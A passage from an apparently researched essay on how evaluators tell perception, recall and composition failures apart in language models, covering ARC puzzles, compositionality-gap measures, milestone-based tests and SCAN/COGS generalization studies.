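| ACRE | None | 32 | 6 | 12 | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| ACRE | Own | 25 | 7 | 18 | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| ACRE | From GPT-4o | 0 | 9 | 41 | 9 of 50 (18%) |

On Mini-ARC, reasoning errors make up only 11 per cent of GPT-4o's failures when it is given no descriptions, but it fails at reasoning on about half of the puzzles that it seems to perceive correctly. If it failed at the same rate on the other puzzles, perfect perception would still leave about half of all the puzzles unsolved. The unsolved share could well be higher, because the puzzles that a model perceives correctly are probably the easier ones. Perception errors explain the failures on Bongard-LOGO and ACRE much better.

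The labels also depend on where the reader draws the line between perception and reasoning. One published example of a perception error is the statement that all numbers in an output grid except the 3s "are turned to 0". Because this describes a change from input to output, another reader might call it a wrong guess at the rule.

### When later reasoning corrects an earlier error

The earliest-fault rule also assumes that an early error persists, but a later step can sometimes undo it. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (Zhou and Kong, 2026) reports this in a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else sees or believes. The model receives video recorded by person A and must identify where person B thinks A is, for example behind B and to the left.

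Zhou and Kong split the task between two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled which way B was facing in the video, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash inferred B's belief from those labels and other information. In one example, B walks out of the room and furniture hides most of the view. Gemini gave the wrong direction, front-right, but DeepSeek used the earlier positions and the surroundings to reach the correct answer, back-right. In another example, Gemini made the same mistake in frame after frame, and DeepSeek repeated it.

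If DeepSeek had corrected the direction in the first example and then made a different error, the earliest-fault rule would have attributed the failure to an error that no longer mattered. Zhou and Kong selected four examples and did not count how often such corrections happen. These corrections are probably limited to certain cases, because the instructions required DeepSeek to adopt Gemini's reported direction whenever B was clearly visible.

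The two-stage system answered at most 50.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 34.4 per cent for Gemini working alone from the same kind of video. As with the puzzles, this gain doesn't isolate the effect of separating the steps, because the system also added a second model and written rules about how to use the evidence.

### Whether the written reasoning shows the real error

Sorting failures by hand works only if the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. Zahedi and colleagues decoded early answers, which is one reason to doubt that it does, although these were rare in ordering puzzles. ARC puzzles look more like ordering puzzles than like two-fact questions, but nobody has shown that the models in Wang and colleagues' study worked out their answers in writing.

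Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". They asked for a rule in words as well as the finished grid, then checked whether the two matched. In over 90 per cent of the cases they examined, the grid fitted the stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct.

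Beger and colleagues take this match as evidence that the stated rules are reasonable stand-ins for the models' reasoning. The match does exclude rules unrelated to the answer, but a model could also reach a grid some other way and then write a rule that fits it equally well. To tell whether the model used the rule or wrote it afterward, an evaluator has to change the written step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. In the rotation puzzle, one could move the yellow cell in the model's notes and check whether the model then rotates the shape by a different amount.

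A single trace is also a small sample. Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times and classed each model's rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. Each model's overall rates were stable, but its rule for a given puzzle fell in the same class all three times in only 54 to 56 per cent of eligible cases. A hand label may therefore describe one run but be weak evidence of why the model finds that puzzle hard.

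The method often can't be used on newer models. Wang and colleagues could not label the failures of o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they did not have the full reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* replaces the human reader with AI coding tools, which compare a model's logged reasoning with a written solution for each game. The tools can go through many more runs, but this approach relies on the same assumption about what the reasoning shows.

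### The same puzzle as text and as an image

A more direct way to test perception is to keep the puzzle the same and change only its format. Beger and colleagues did this for ConceptARC. In the text version, each grid is a table of digits from 0 to 9 that stand for colours. The table below shows the share of correct grids at medium reasoning effort:

| Solver | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
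|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73% | not tested |

The rules are the same in both versions, so inability to find them can't explain these large drops. Anyone who tested o3 only with images would have badly underestimated its reasoning. With Python, o3 could run image-processing programs, and its score rose to 29.2 per cent.

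On some image puzzles, the models saw enough of the examples to infer the rule but then went wrong on the test grid. With Python available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the image puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent. The models often got the size of the test grid wrong, which is a perception error, but they also had to write out every cell as a digit, while the human participants had an editing tool.

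Text scores can overstate how often a model finds the intended rule. About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids in the text version came with a rule that was wrong or that relied on something the designers had not intended, such as the numerical order of the colour codes. For people, the share was about 7 per cent.

The comparison supports Wang and colleagues' claim for models that receive images. It is weaker evidence about ARC scores in general, because nearly all ARC evaluations use text. The *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes the puzzles' native format as lists of integers. A perception problem could explain low scores on text evaluations only if models misread grids given as digits.

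A model may fail an ARC puzzle because it misperceives the grid. *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (anokas) argues that a model has to relate many tokens that are far apart in the text. In a grid 30 cells wide, for example, a cell and the one directly below it are 30 numbers apart. *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025) tested nine formats, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the digits of each row ran together, the model placed a green cell one column too far to the right. With spaces between the digits, it located that cell and four other single cells correctly.

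Wen and colleagues got the most reliable execution by giving the model both text and images, which raised the median similarity between its grids and the correct ones by about 0.20 over text alone. They studied only five puzzles in detail, but *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) also reports that combining the two formats works better than using either alone. Adding pictures had the opposite effect on the spatial puzzles in *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), where Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell to 2.8 per cent when it received pictures in addition to the text. The model still had the full text, so an added picture can evidently interfere with a description that the model could otherwise use.

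Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained an image-processing network from scratch on ARC data alone, without using language, and trained it further on each new puzzle. The network solved 60.4 per cent of the first ARC benchmark. This supports Wang and colleagues' warning that a high ARC score need not reflect general reasoning, but it doesn't show why language models fail.

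### What the current scores add

When Wang and colleagues revised their study, the best score they could cite on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the benchmark, was 54.2 per cent. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on the first version, 95.8 per cent on the second and 100 per cent on the third. Claude Fable 5.2 and the best Gemini 4 model were close behind. The leading models now make few errors of any kind on these puzzles, so the perception bottleneck is a finding about models from 2023 to 2025. The scores alone don't show whether perception or reasoning improved more.

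The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by acting. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes failures there mainly to perception. Its strongest result comes from testing nine ways of presenting the opening frames of two games. A better presentation raised the model's score for understanding the scene from 3 to 25 out of 28, though this score doesn't measure how many games the model wins.

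The test set-up can also lower scores on ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to a set-up that did not retain the model's reasoning as the game went on. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a similar effect in September. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6 per cent when the set-up also preserved its earlier reasoning. Sorting the failures under the notes-only set-up into perception and reasoning errors would not have shown that the loss of earlier reasoning contributed to them.

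## Models that solve every part and fail the whole

In the experiments on visual puzzles, researchers improved one step and measured how much the final score rose. Evaluators can also test each step on its own and then give the model the whole task. If the model passes every test but fails the whole task, the natural conclusion is that it can't combine the steps. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens among cases where the model answers every sub-question correctly.

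Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022. They asked GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge that each required two facts. The models consistently failed combined questions whose parts they could answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the test with newer models on four tasks, using 100 examples of each. The tasks were to give the birth year of a book's author, the capital of the country where a park is located, the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, and twice the sum of a number and 100.

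| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with written reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, with written reasoning | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but Llama 3 did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters. In a wider set of 18 tasks, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters had gaps between 20 and 100 per cent. How often it solved all the parts of a task did not predict how often it solved the whole.

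The combined questions may also be harder for reasons other than the need to combine facts. The prompt in the main tests contained ten solved examples and no instructions, so the model had to infer the rule. A two-step rule is probably harder to infer than either of its parts, and this extra difficulty would widen the gap even for a model that combines facts well.

### A gap without any failure to combine

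Suppose a model recalls each of two facts correctly with probability 0.8 on every attempt, independently, and always combines them correctly. When the evaluator asks for the facts separately, the model gets both right in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8). To answer the combined question, it has to recall both facts again, and it succeeds with probability 0.64 whatever happened in the separate tests. It therefore fails in 36 per cent of the cases where both separate answers were right, and the evaluator would report a compositionality gap of 36 per cent even though the model combines facts perfectly.

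With k facts and a recall probability of p, this false gap is 1 − pᵏ. It is 59 per cent for four facts when p is 0.8, and 34 per cent for eight facts when p is 0.95.

The size of the false gap depends on how recall varies across facts as well as on the average recall rate. Suppose the model always recalls half of the facts and recalls each of the others with probability 0.6. The average is still 0.8, but a fact that the model got right once is now more likely to be one it always recalls. The chance of getting it right again is 0.85, and the false gap for two facts falls to 28 per cent. If the model always recalls 80 per cent of the facts and never recalls the rest, there is no false gap.

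The same arithmetic gives a rough check on published figures. If unreliable recall alone explained GPT-4o's 49 per cent gap, the model would repeat a correct answer to a sub-question only 71 per cent of the time. That rate could be right for the birth years of minor authors, but it seems too low for capital cities or for adding 100 to a number. o4-mini's 18 per cent gap would require a repeat rate of 91 per cent, which is easier to believe. An evaluator can measure the repeat rate by rephrasing the sub-questions and asking them again.

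### Combining facts without written reasoning

A model's correct immediate answer to a two-fact question does not prove that it combined the facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" in the same training texts, or may guess a common answer. Such shortcuts make the compositionality gap look too small. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions in which the starting name and the answer might have appeared together in training.

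Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, also tried to prevent shortcuts. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). Greenblatt designed the question templates so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. The models had to answer immediately:

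| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. The results for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that end with the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no information about the question but give the model more tokens to compute over. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 and 18 per cent. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning may still have inflated its scores, though the chance is small. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

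These are plain accuracies, so some of the errors come from facts the models couldn't recall. Two further questions better separate those errors from failures to combine facts. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. Greenblatt then asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Opus 4.5 was wrong in all 128 attempts. Unreliable recall of Euler's age cannot explain this, and a model this strong can almost certainly identify element 82.

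On larger sets of similar questions, Opus 4.5 got 85.7 per cent of the sums right but named the right element only 7.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89 per cent on the sums and 36 per cent on the elements. A model can recall two facts in parallel before adding them, but it cannot look up the element until it has the sum.

Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. A model that correctly answers a separate question about a fact may therefore still be unable to use that fact as a step towards another answer.

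### Checking that the facts are stable

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) use a "double gate" to deal with unreliable recall. They tested open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 390 questions about the dates of historical events. Under this gate, a question counts only if the model states each fact correctly in response to all four of its paraphrases and answers each sub-question correctly on its own. The residual composition failure is the share of these questions that the model still gets wrong.

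The simplest questions ask which of two events came first, and the events are always more than 50 years apart. Three models with similar factual knowledge gave very different results:

| Model | Correct answers about single facts | Questions passing both checks | Wrong combined answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 17 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0% | 19 | 9 (47%) |

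The samples are small. Qwen3-8B failed none of its 17 questions, but its true failure rate could still be almost 20 per cent, so its lead over Qwen2.5 may be due to chance. The difference between 0 of 17 and 9 of 19 is too large to be due to chance, but other tests by Yu and colleagues suggest that it overstates how much the models differ. On 360 other short questions, DeepHermes-3 failed 16.4 per cent, Qwen2.5 failed 10.8 per cent and Qwen3-8B failed none. On about 100 questions that mixed science and history, all three failed between 21 and 27 per cent.

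Some of these additional tests have faulty answer keys. One question asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the Moon landing. A model answered with Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which fits, but the answer key required the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another answer key wrongly places the French Revolution between the invention of the light bulb and the end of the First World War. Yu and colleagues present both as examples of failed composition. This kind of error is much less likely in the question about two widely separated events.

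To find out how much unreliable recall contributes, Yu and colleagues recalculated the failure rates on the main benchmark using only the sub-question check. The rates were 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, depending on the model. The paraphrase check had removed 15 to 44 per cent of the questions that passed the sub-question check, so the models recalled many facts unreliably, but most of the measured failure remained without those questions.

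The double gate works by separating reliable facts from unreliable ones. In the earlier example, the model always recalls half of the facts and recalls each of the others with probability 0.6. Few of the unreliable facts pass all five tests (four paraphrases and a sub-question), so the false gap falls from 28 to 6 per cent. If the model instead recalls every fact with probability 0.8, passing five tests doesn't make a fact more likely to pass a sixth, and the false gap stays at 36 per cent. An evaluator would have some warning, because only 11 per cent of two-fact questions would pass both checks.

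Scoring errors and refusals also inflate the failure rates. A language model graded the answers, and in a sample weighted towards disputed cases it accepted only 56 per cent of the answers that a person judged correct. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 failures from the two additional tests and attributed 70 to scoring or format. Refusals depend on the prompt. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 had passed both checks, the share for which it declared the evidence insufficient rose from 3.3 to 25.4 per cent when Yu and colleagues removed the instruction to reason in one to four sentences.

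Failures were much more common when a question involved more facts. When asked to put four events in order, Qwen3-8B failed 13 of the 14 questions that passed both checks. When it could reason at length in writing before answering, it corrected 13 of 18 failures on questions with about four facts, 7 of 10 with about six and 3 of 4 with about eight. Its failure rate fell to 4 per cent on ordering questions, but was still 53 per cent on questions about which events came before or after a given one. Yu and colleagues conclude that most failures come from too little computation while answering rather than a permanent inability to combine facts.

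Training on combined questions also reduced the failures, with little change in factual recall. After Qwen2.5 trained on 120 questions about two or four facts, its failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 69.8 to 24.5 per cent. But the benchmark contains exactly 120 such questions, so the test may have repeated training questions. The smaller drop on six-fact questions, from 78.9 to 59.5 per cent, is better evidence because the model had not trained on questions about six facts.

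### Supplying the answers to every part

An evaluator can also take recall out of the test by giving the model the answers to the parts. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, do this for mathematics problems with a procedure called OracleLadder:

1. GPT-5.4 receives a problem with its solution and writes a list of milestones. Each milestone is a small problem of its own, with an answer that a program can check. The last step, which joins the intermediate results into the final answer, stays off the list because it would give the answer away.
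2. The tested model tries each milestone separately, eight times. One correct answer is enough to pass a milestone, and the model has to pass all of them.
3. The model tries the full problem eight times without help, eight times with the list of milestones, and eight times with the list and the correct answers. Again, one correct answer in eight counts as a success.

For the fruit question, one milestone might be to decide whether a grape is a fruit. The most extensive help would be to give the model the correct decision for all seven words, which is a form of step repair that covers every step except the last.

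The results of the separate tests and the full problem together place each failure in one of five categories. The last three columns give the number of problems, out of 354, for three of the six models tested:

| Category | Milestones alone | Least help that led to a solution | Qwen3-8B-Base | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Solved directly) | Passed or failed | None | 76 | 161 | 143 |
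| Roadmap gap | All passed | List | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| Milestone-execution gap | All passed | List and answers | 23 | 14 | 6 |
| Composition gap | All passed | No help was enough | 171 | 118 | 125 |
| Missing-milestone gap | At least one failed | List, or list and answers | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| Capability gap | At least one failed | No help was enough | 31 | 22 | 46 |

The composition gap consists of problems where the model passed each milestone separately but failed the full problem even when given all the milestone answers. It was the largest of the five categories for every model, at 33 to 48 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.5 reviewed these cases and attributed 22 to 29 per cent of them to grading or format errors, such as a correct answer that the checking program could not read. Without those cases, the composition gap covers 24 to 37 per cent of the problems.

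Extra text might help a model whatever it contains, so Wang and colleagues also tried mismatched help. They supplied a list from a different problem, general advice on breaking a problem into steps, or the right list with answers taken from other problems. A version of Qwen3-8B-Base with further training, partly on milestones, gave these results:

| Help | Problems solved, out of 354 |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
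| List from a different problem | 78 |
| General advice | 96 |
| Right list | 123 |
| Right list, wrong answers | 119 |
| Right list, right answers | 140 |

The right list helped, but a list from another problem and general advice did not. The pattern was similar on 38 AIME mathematics competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in an initial test. The model solved 17 of them with the right list, 5 with a list from another problem, 5 with general advice and 2 without help.

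Giving the models wrong milestone answers did surprisingly little harm. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 163 problems when given the right answers and 160 when given wrong ones, and gpt-oss-20b solved 194 and 187. Both differences could be chance. The models probably often worked out the milestones themselves and ignored the answers in the prompt. If a model ignores the supplied answers, as it might ignore printed fruit labels, its failure doesn't show that it can't combine them.

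### How much of the composition gap is a failure to combine

Wang and colleagues selected problems that already showed the pattern they then measured. They started with 2,000 problems and obtained valid milestone lists for 1,024. They kept the 731 problems where Qwen3-8B-Base failed all eight direct attempts but solved every milestone at least once. Of these, 354 had two or more milestones. The 33 to 48 per cent figure therefore applies to this set, not to mathematics problems in general.

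They also ran the procedure on problems chosen only because Qwen3-8B had failed them. None of the 35 MATH500 problems and one of the 38 AIME problems fell into the composition gap. These results do not refute the main finding. The milestone lists were longer, and Qwen3-8B passed every milestone for only one of the 73 problems, so almost no problem could have fallen into the gap.

A problem's category also depends on who writes its list of milestones. For 39 of the original problems, a second model wrote new lists with about three times as many milestones. With the original lists, 12 of these problems fell into the composition gap for gpt-oss-20b. With the new lists, all 12 left it, and 11 of them moved to the capability gap because the model now failed at least one milestone. Only one other problem moved into the composition gap. The effect of giving the model the milestones varied less between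 the two sets of lists. On 53 problems, gpt-oss-20b either succeeded with both sets or failed with both in 83 per cent of cases when it received only the list, and in 87 per cent when it also received the answers.

One success in eight attempts is weak evidence that a model can do a step. A model that solves a milestone on a quarter of its attempts will succeed at least once in eight attempts 90 per cent of the time. If a problem has two such milestones and the model combines results perfectly, it will get both milestones right on only 6 per cent of its attempts without help, and will fail all eight attempts at the full problem 60 per cent of the time. The same problem arises in the example with a recall probability of 0.8. It affects attempts without help and attempts with only the list, but not attempts with supplied answers, provided the model uses them, because it no longer has to find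 those answers itself.

Missing milestones are a more serious objection, because even when the milestone answers are supplied, the model still has to do any omitted step itself, and no separate test has shown that it can. Two of the researchers read 100 problems that the model with milestone training had failed at every level of help. They judged that the list omitted a step in 50, the reference answer was faulty or ambiguous in 26, and the model failed to combine the steps in 18. In the other six, the problem was too hard or a milestone did not make sense on its own. The count of 18 is conservative, because a fixed rule favoured the other explanations whenever the two readers disagreed.

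This model failed 189 of the 354 problems at every level of help. If 18 per cent of those were genuine failures to combine, they would make up about 10 per cent of the whole set. Removing only the likely grading errors leaves 36 per cent for the same model, so the range of 24 to 37 per cent probably greatly overestimates failures to combine.

Even the 18 cases look doubtful on a second test. The same model solved 11 of them at least once when it tried again, six without any help. The researchers later gave the 18 problems, with all the milestone answers, to Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, and graded the responses by hand. It solved 16 at least once in eight attempts. Of the two it never solved, one had wrong milestone answers. The other is a clear failure, because Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight separate attempts and received both answers, but still gave the final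 area as 5 or 65/4 every time. The correct area is 19/4, which gpt-oss-20b found in six of eight attempts with the same help.

That case shows that a model can fail with every milestone answer available, but not what went wrong in the last step, because OracleLadder never tests that step separately. If an evaluator supplied all seven fruit labels and the model failed because it couldn't count, the failure would be classed as part of the composition gap, even though counting is a subskill like recognising fruits. An evaluator could set the same operation as an independent problem with different numbers to find out whether the model can't do the operation or fails to use the earlier results in it.

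A small programming test avoids most of the trouble with missing steps. For each of 10 problems, a model wrote helper functions and a complete program, and the researchers accepted them only if they all passed their tests. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 6.5 per cent of its attempts without help, 41.2 per cent with descriptions of the helpers and 88.8 per cent with the working helpers. With the working helpers, it solved every problem at least once, so the composition gap contained no problems. Ten problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the composition gap in mathematics might also shrink considerably if someone checked that every list of steps was complete.

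### Wrong answers with the evidence already supplied

Many applications search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, so the model can read the facts instead of recalling them. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models chemistry questions with one to four steps, together with every paragraph needed to answer them. The paragraphs raised average accuracy from 37 to 69 per cent, but almost a third of the answers were still wrong.

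Astaraki and colleagues define a composition failure as a case where the retrieved text contains the correct item but the final answer names another one, is vague or merges several. This is broader than the compositionality gap because it includes cases in which the model misread a paragraph and never had the right facts to combine. Many of the errors also disappeared when prompts asked the models to reason step by step, with GPT-4o's accuracy on the same evidence rising from 56 to 78 per cent.

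## What research on compositional generalization shows about failures to combine

Researchers who study compositional generalization usually train the model themselves, so they know which facts were in its training data and in which combinations. An evaluator who tests a finished language model rarely knows this. The researchers train the model on some combinations of parts, then test it on combinations of the same parts that they held back.

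The question behind these experiments dates to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. They argued that there is no reason to expect systematicity from neural networks, which learn by association, because a network could learn either sentence without the other. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) lists later attempts to prove them wrong and describes the evidence as inconclusive.

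A model might count apples and cherries correctly in any list and learn separately that a durian is a fruit, yet leave the durian out of its count. The fault seems to lie in combining, since the model knows every part and only the combination is new, but this assumes that a model that knows a part in one setting can also use it in another.

### Commands that a network has never seen

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, four times over. They trained recurrent networks, the main type for language before transformers, and varied which commands they held back for the test:

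| Commands held back | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The networks could handle many new combinations. One that trained on only 4 per cent of the commands got about 93 per cent of the others right. But their successes didn't follow simple rules. One network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

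The networks that failed on long commands had seen every word in many combinations, so misreading a single word is unlikely to explain the failures. Part of the problem was that the networks ended their output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni made the best network continue until its output had the correct length, a form of step repair, accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, recovering about half of the lost accuracy. Even then, accuracy fell from 96 per cent on commands needing 24 actions to 23 per cent on those needing 48.

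### A word that the network has met only alone

"Jump" and "turn left" each appeared in training only as a complete command, and the networks translated both correctly. However, the action of turning left also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", while the action of jumping occurs only with "jump".

Lake and Baroni compared the vectors that one network had formed for the commands, using a similarity score on which 1 means the same direction. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not learned that "jump" is the same kind of word as "run", so a rule for "twice" that works on verbs may fail on "jump". On this explanation, the fault is in how the network represents "jump", even though it translates the word correctly on its own.

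Lake and Baroni tried to rule out a lack of evidence about "jump" as the cause of the failure by adding a few combined commands with the word to the training data. The network got 38.3 per cent of the remaining combinations right with 8 examples, 77.8 per cent with 16, and 88.4 per cent with 32. Lake and Baroni concluded that a lack of evidence was not the whole problem, because a learner that had found the rules would not need so many examples. But accuracy would also rise gradually if the vector for "jump" improved gradually. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether that vector had moved close to the one for "run" after 8 examples. If it had, and the network still got most new combinations wrong, the fault would lie in how it combined words.

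Another solution is to test only words that the network has already used in combinations. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which Loula, Lake and Baroni tested networks on commands such as "jump around right" after training them on "jump", "around" and "right" in other commands. They again concluded that the networks had not learned to combine systematically. This is stronger evidence of a failure to combine than the original "jump" test.

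There is also evidence that models fail because they haven't learned how an individual word behaves. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) mentions a network that solved all of SCAN's tests with a new verb. Its design makes verbs interchangeable, so replacing one verb with another in the command changes only the corresponding action in the output. The network therefore doesn't have to learn that "jump" behaves like "run". But the design also affects how the network combines words, so its success doesn't show whether other models fail at learning the verb or at combining it with other words.

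Before testing the model on new lists containing "durian", the evaluator should check that it identifies a durian as a fruit and counts it correctly in other lists. If the model then fails on a new list, the evaluator can replace "durian" with "apple" and test it again. If the model now counts correctly, it can count a list of that length and arrangement, and the evaluator should look more closely at how it handles "durian".

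Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, made this kind of replacement with a language model that had learned to predict how each line of a program changes its variables. The programs applied several functions in turn. With five functions, the model was right on all 70 programs that handled data other than text strings, such as numbers and lists. On programs that handled strings, it was right 75 per cent of the time with two functions and 25 per cent with five.

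Rahmani kept only string functions that the model could apply alone at least 90 per cent of the time. The model's average on these was 95.3 per cent, so if its errors were independent, it would get about 79 per cent of the five-function programs right. An evaluator who tested only strings might blame the gap between that figure and the actual 25 per cent on a failure to combine functions. But the results for the other data types show that the model can carry results through five functions, though those functions may have been easier and there were only ten programs for each type.

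Rahmani attributes the failures to tokenization. The separator "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but that token doesn't appear in the tokenized string "a-.-.b", so the model can fail to find the separator there. After a few functions have been applied, the strings may also look quite different from those in the single-function test.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this problem. If ε is the model's error rate on single steps, its failure rate on the whole task is at most C × ε. To find C, one divides how often each kind of input occurs across all the steps of the whole task by its share of the single-step test, and takes the largest result. If a ten-step task has the same mix of inputs as the test, C is 10, and an error rate of 1 per cent means that at most 10 per cent of full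 tasks fail. If instead a difficult kind of input makes up 0.1 per cent of the test but occurs once in every full task, C is at least 1,000. At the same error rate, the formula then guarantees nothing, and the model could fail every full task because of one kind of input that the test hardly covered.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by collecting the intermediate results that arise in the full task and testing each step on those.

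### New words and new structures

In COGS, a test by Kim and Linzen, a network must translate English sentences into logical formulas. Some test sentences use a familiar word in a new role within a familiar structure. For example, a noun such as "hedgehog" that was only a subject in training may appear as an object. Other sentences have new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training. Transformers and recurrent networks were almost perfect on sentences like those in training but did poorly on the new combinations, where results varied widely between training runs. They did much worse on new structures than on new roles for words.

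*Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) describes the cases with new roles as "smart template filling". *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) reports that many kinds of network can learn to handle these cases, but that new structures required systems with some built-in knowledge of sentence structure. The distinction helps with diagnosis. A network that fails on "hedgehog" as an object may have a poor representation of that word, as with "jump". If it fails on deep nesting after meeting all the words in many roles, the problem is unlikely to lie in any single word.

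*Compositionality decomposed* goes further and distinguishes five abilities that researchers had grouped under one name. The fruit-list versions below are illustrations:

| Ability | What it involves | A version for the fruit list |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Handling new combinations of known parts | Counting "durian" after learning the word elsewhere |
| Productivity | Handling longer inputs than those in training | Counting in lists of 60 words after training on lists of up to 30 |
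| Substitutivity | Giving the same result when a synonym replaces a word | Treating "kiwi" and "kiwifruit" alike |
| Localism | Working out smaller parts before larger ones | Giving a total that matches separate counts of the two halves |
| Overgeneralisation | Applying a rule even to its exceptions | Counting "fruit bat" because most names containing "fruit" are fruits |

SCAN's "jump" test measures systematicity, and its test of long commands measures productivity. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

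The poor scores on "jump" depended on how the network was trained. Lake and Baroni had suggested in the original study that a network might discover general rules if it practised in many environments with similar rules. They tested this in 2023 in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, training a transformer on a long series of small tasks in which words kept changing their meanings, so that memorising a word helped little while combining words correctly always helped. The network made almost no errors on the "jump" test or on COGS sentences that put words in new roles, but it still failed on SCAN's long commands and on the new sentence structures in COGS. A standard network can therefore learn to use a new word systematically without learning to handle greater length or deeper nesting.

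### Following an error through a multiplication

SCAN and COGS score only the final output. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) also checked the intermediate steps. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two adjacent numbers. They represented each calculation as a graph, with a point for every intermediate value and arrows leading to it from the values it depends on.

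To multiply 7 by 49, one calculates 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. One then calculates 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes 34 before the 3 to get 343. Dziri and colleagues checked whether each value a model wrote was correct and whether it followed from the values the model had already calculated. A local error is a wrong calculation from correct values, a propagation error is a correct calculation from a wrong value, and a restoration error is a correct value reached through a wrong calculation.

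| Case | 7 × 9 | Carried digit | 28 + carried digit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 63 | 6 | 34 | 343 |
| Local error that propagates | 53 | 5 | 33 | 333 |
| Local error, later restored | 53 | 5 | 34 | 343 |

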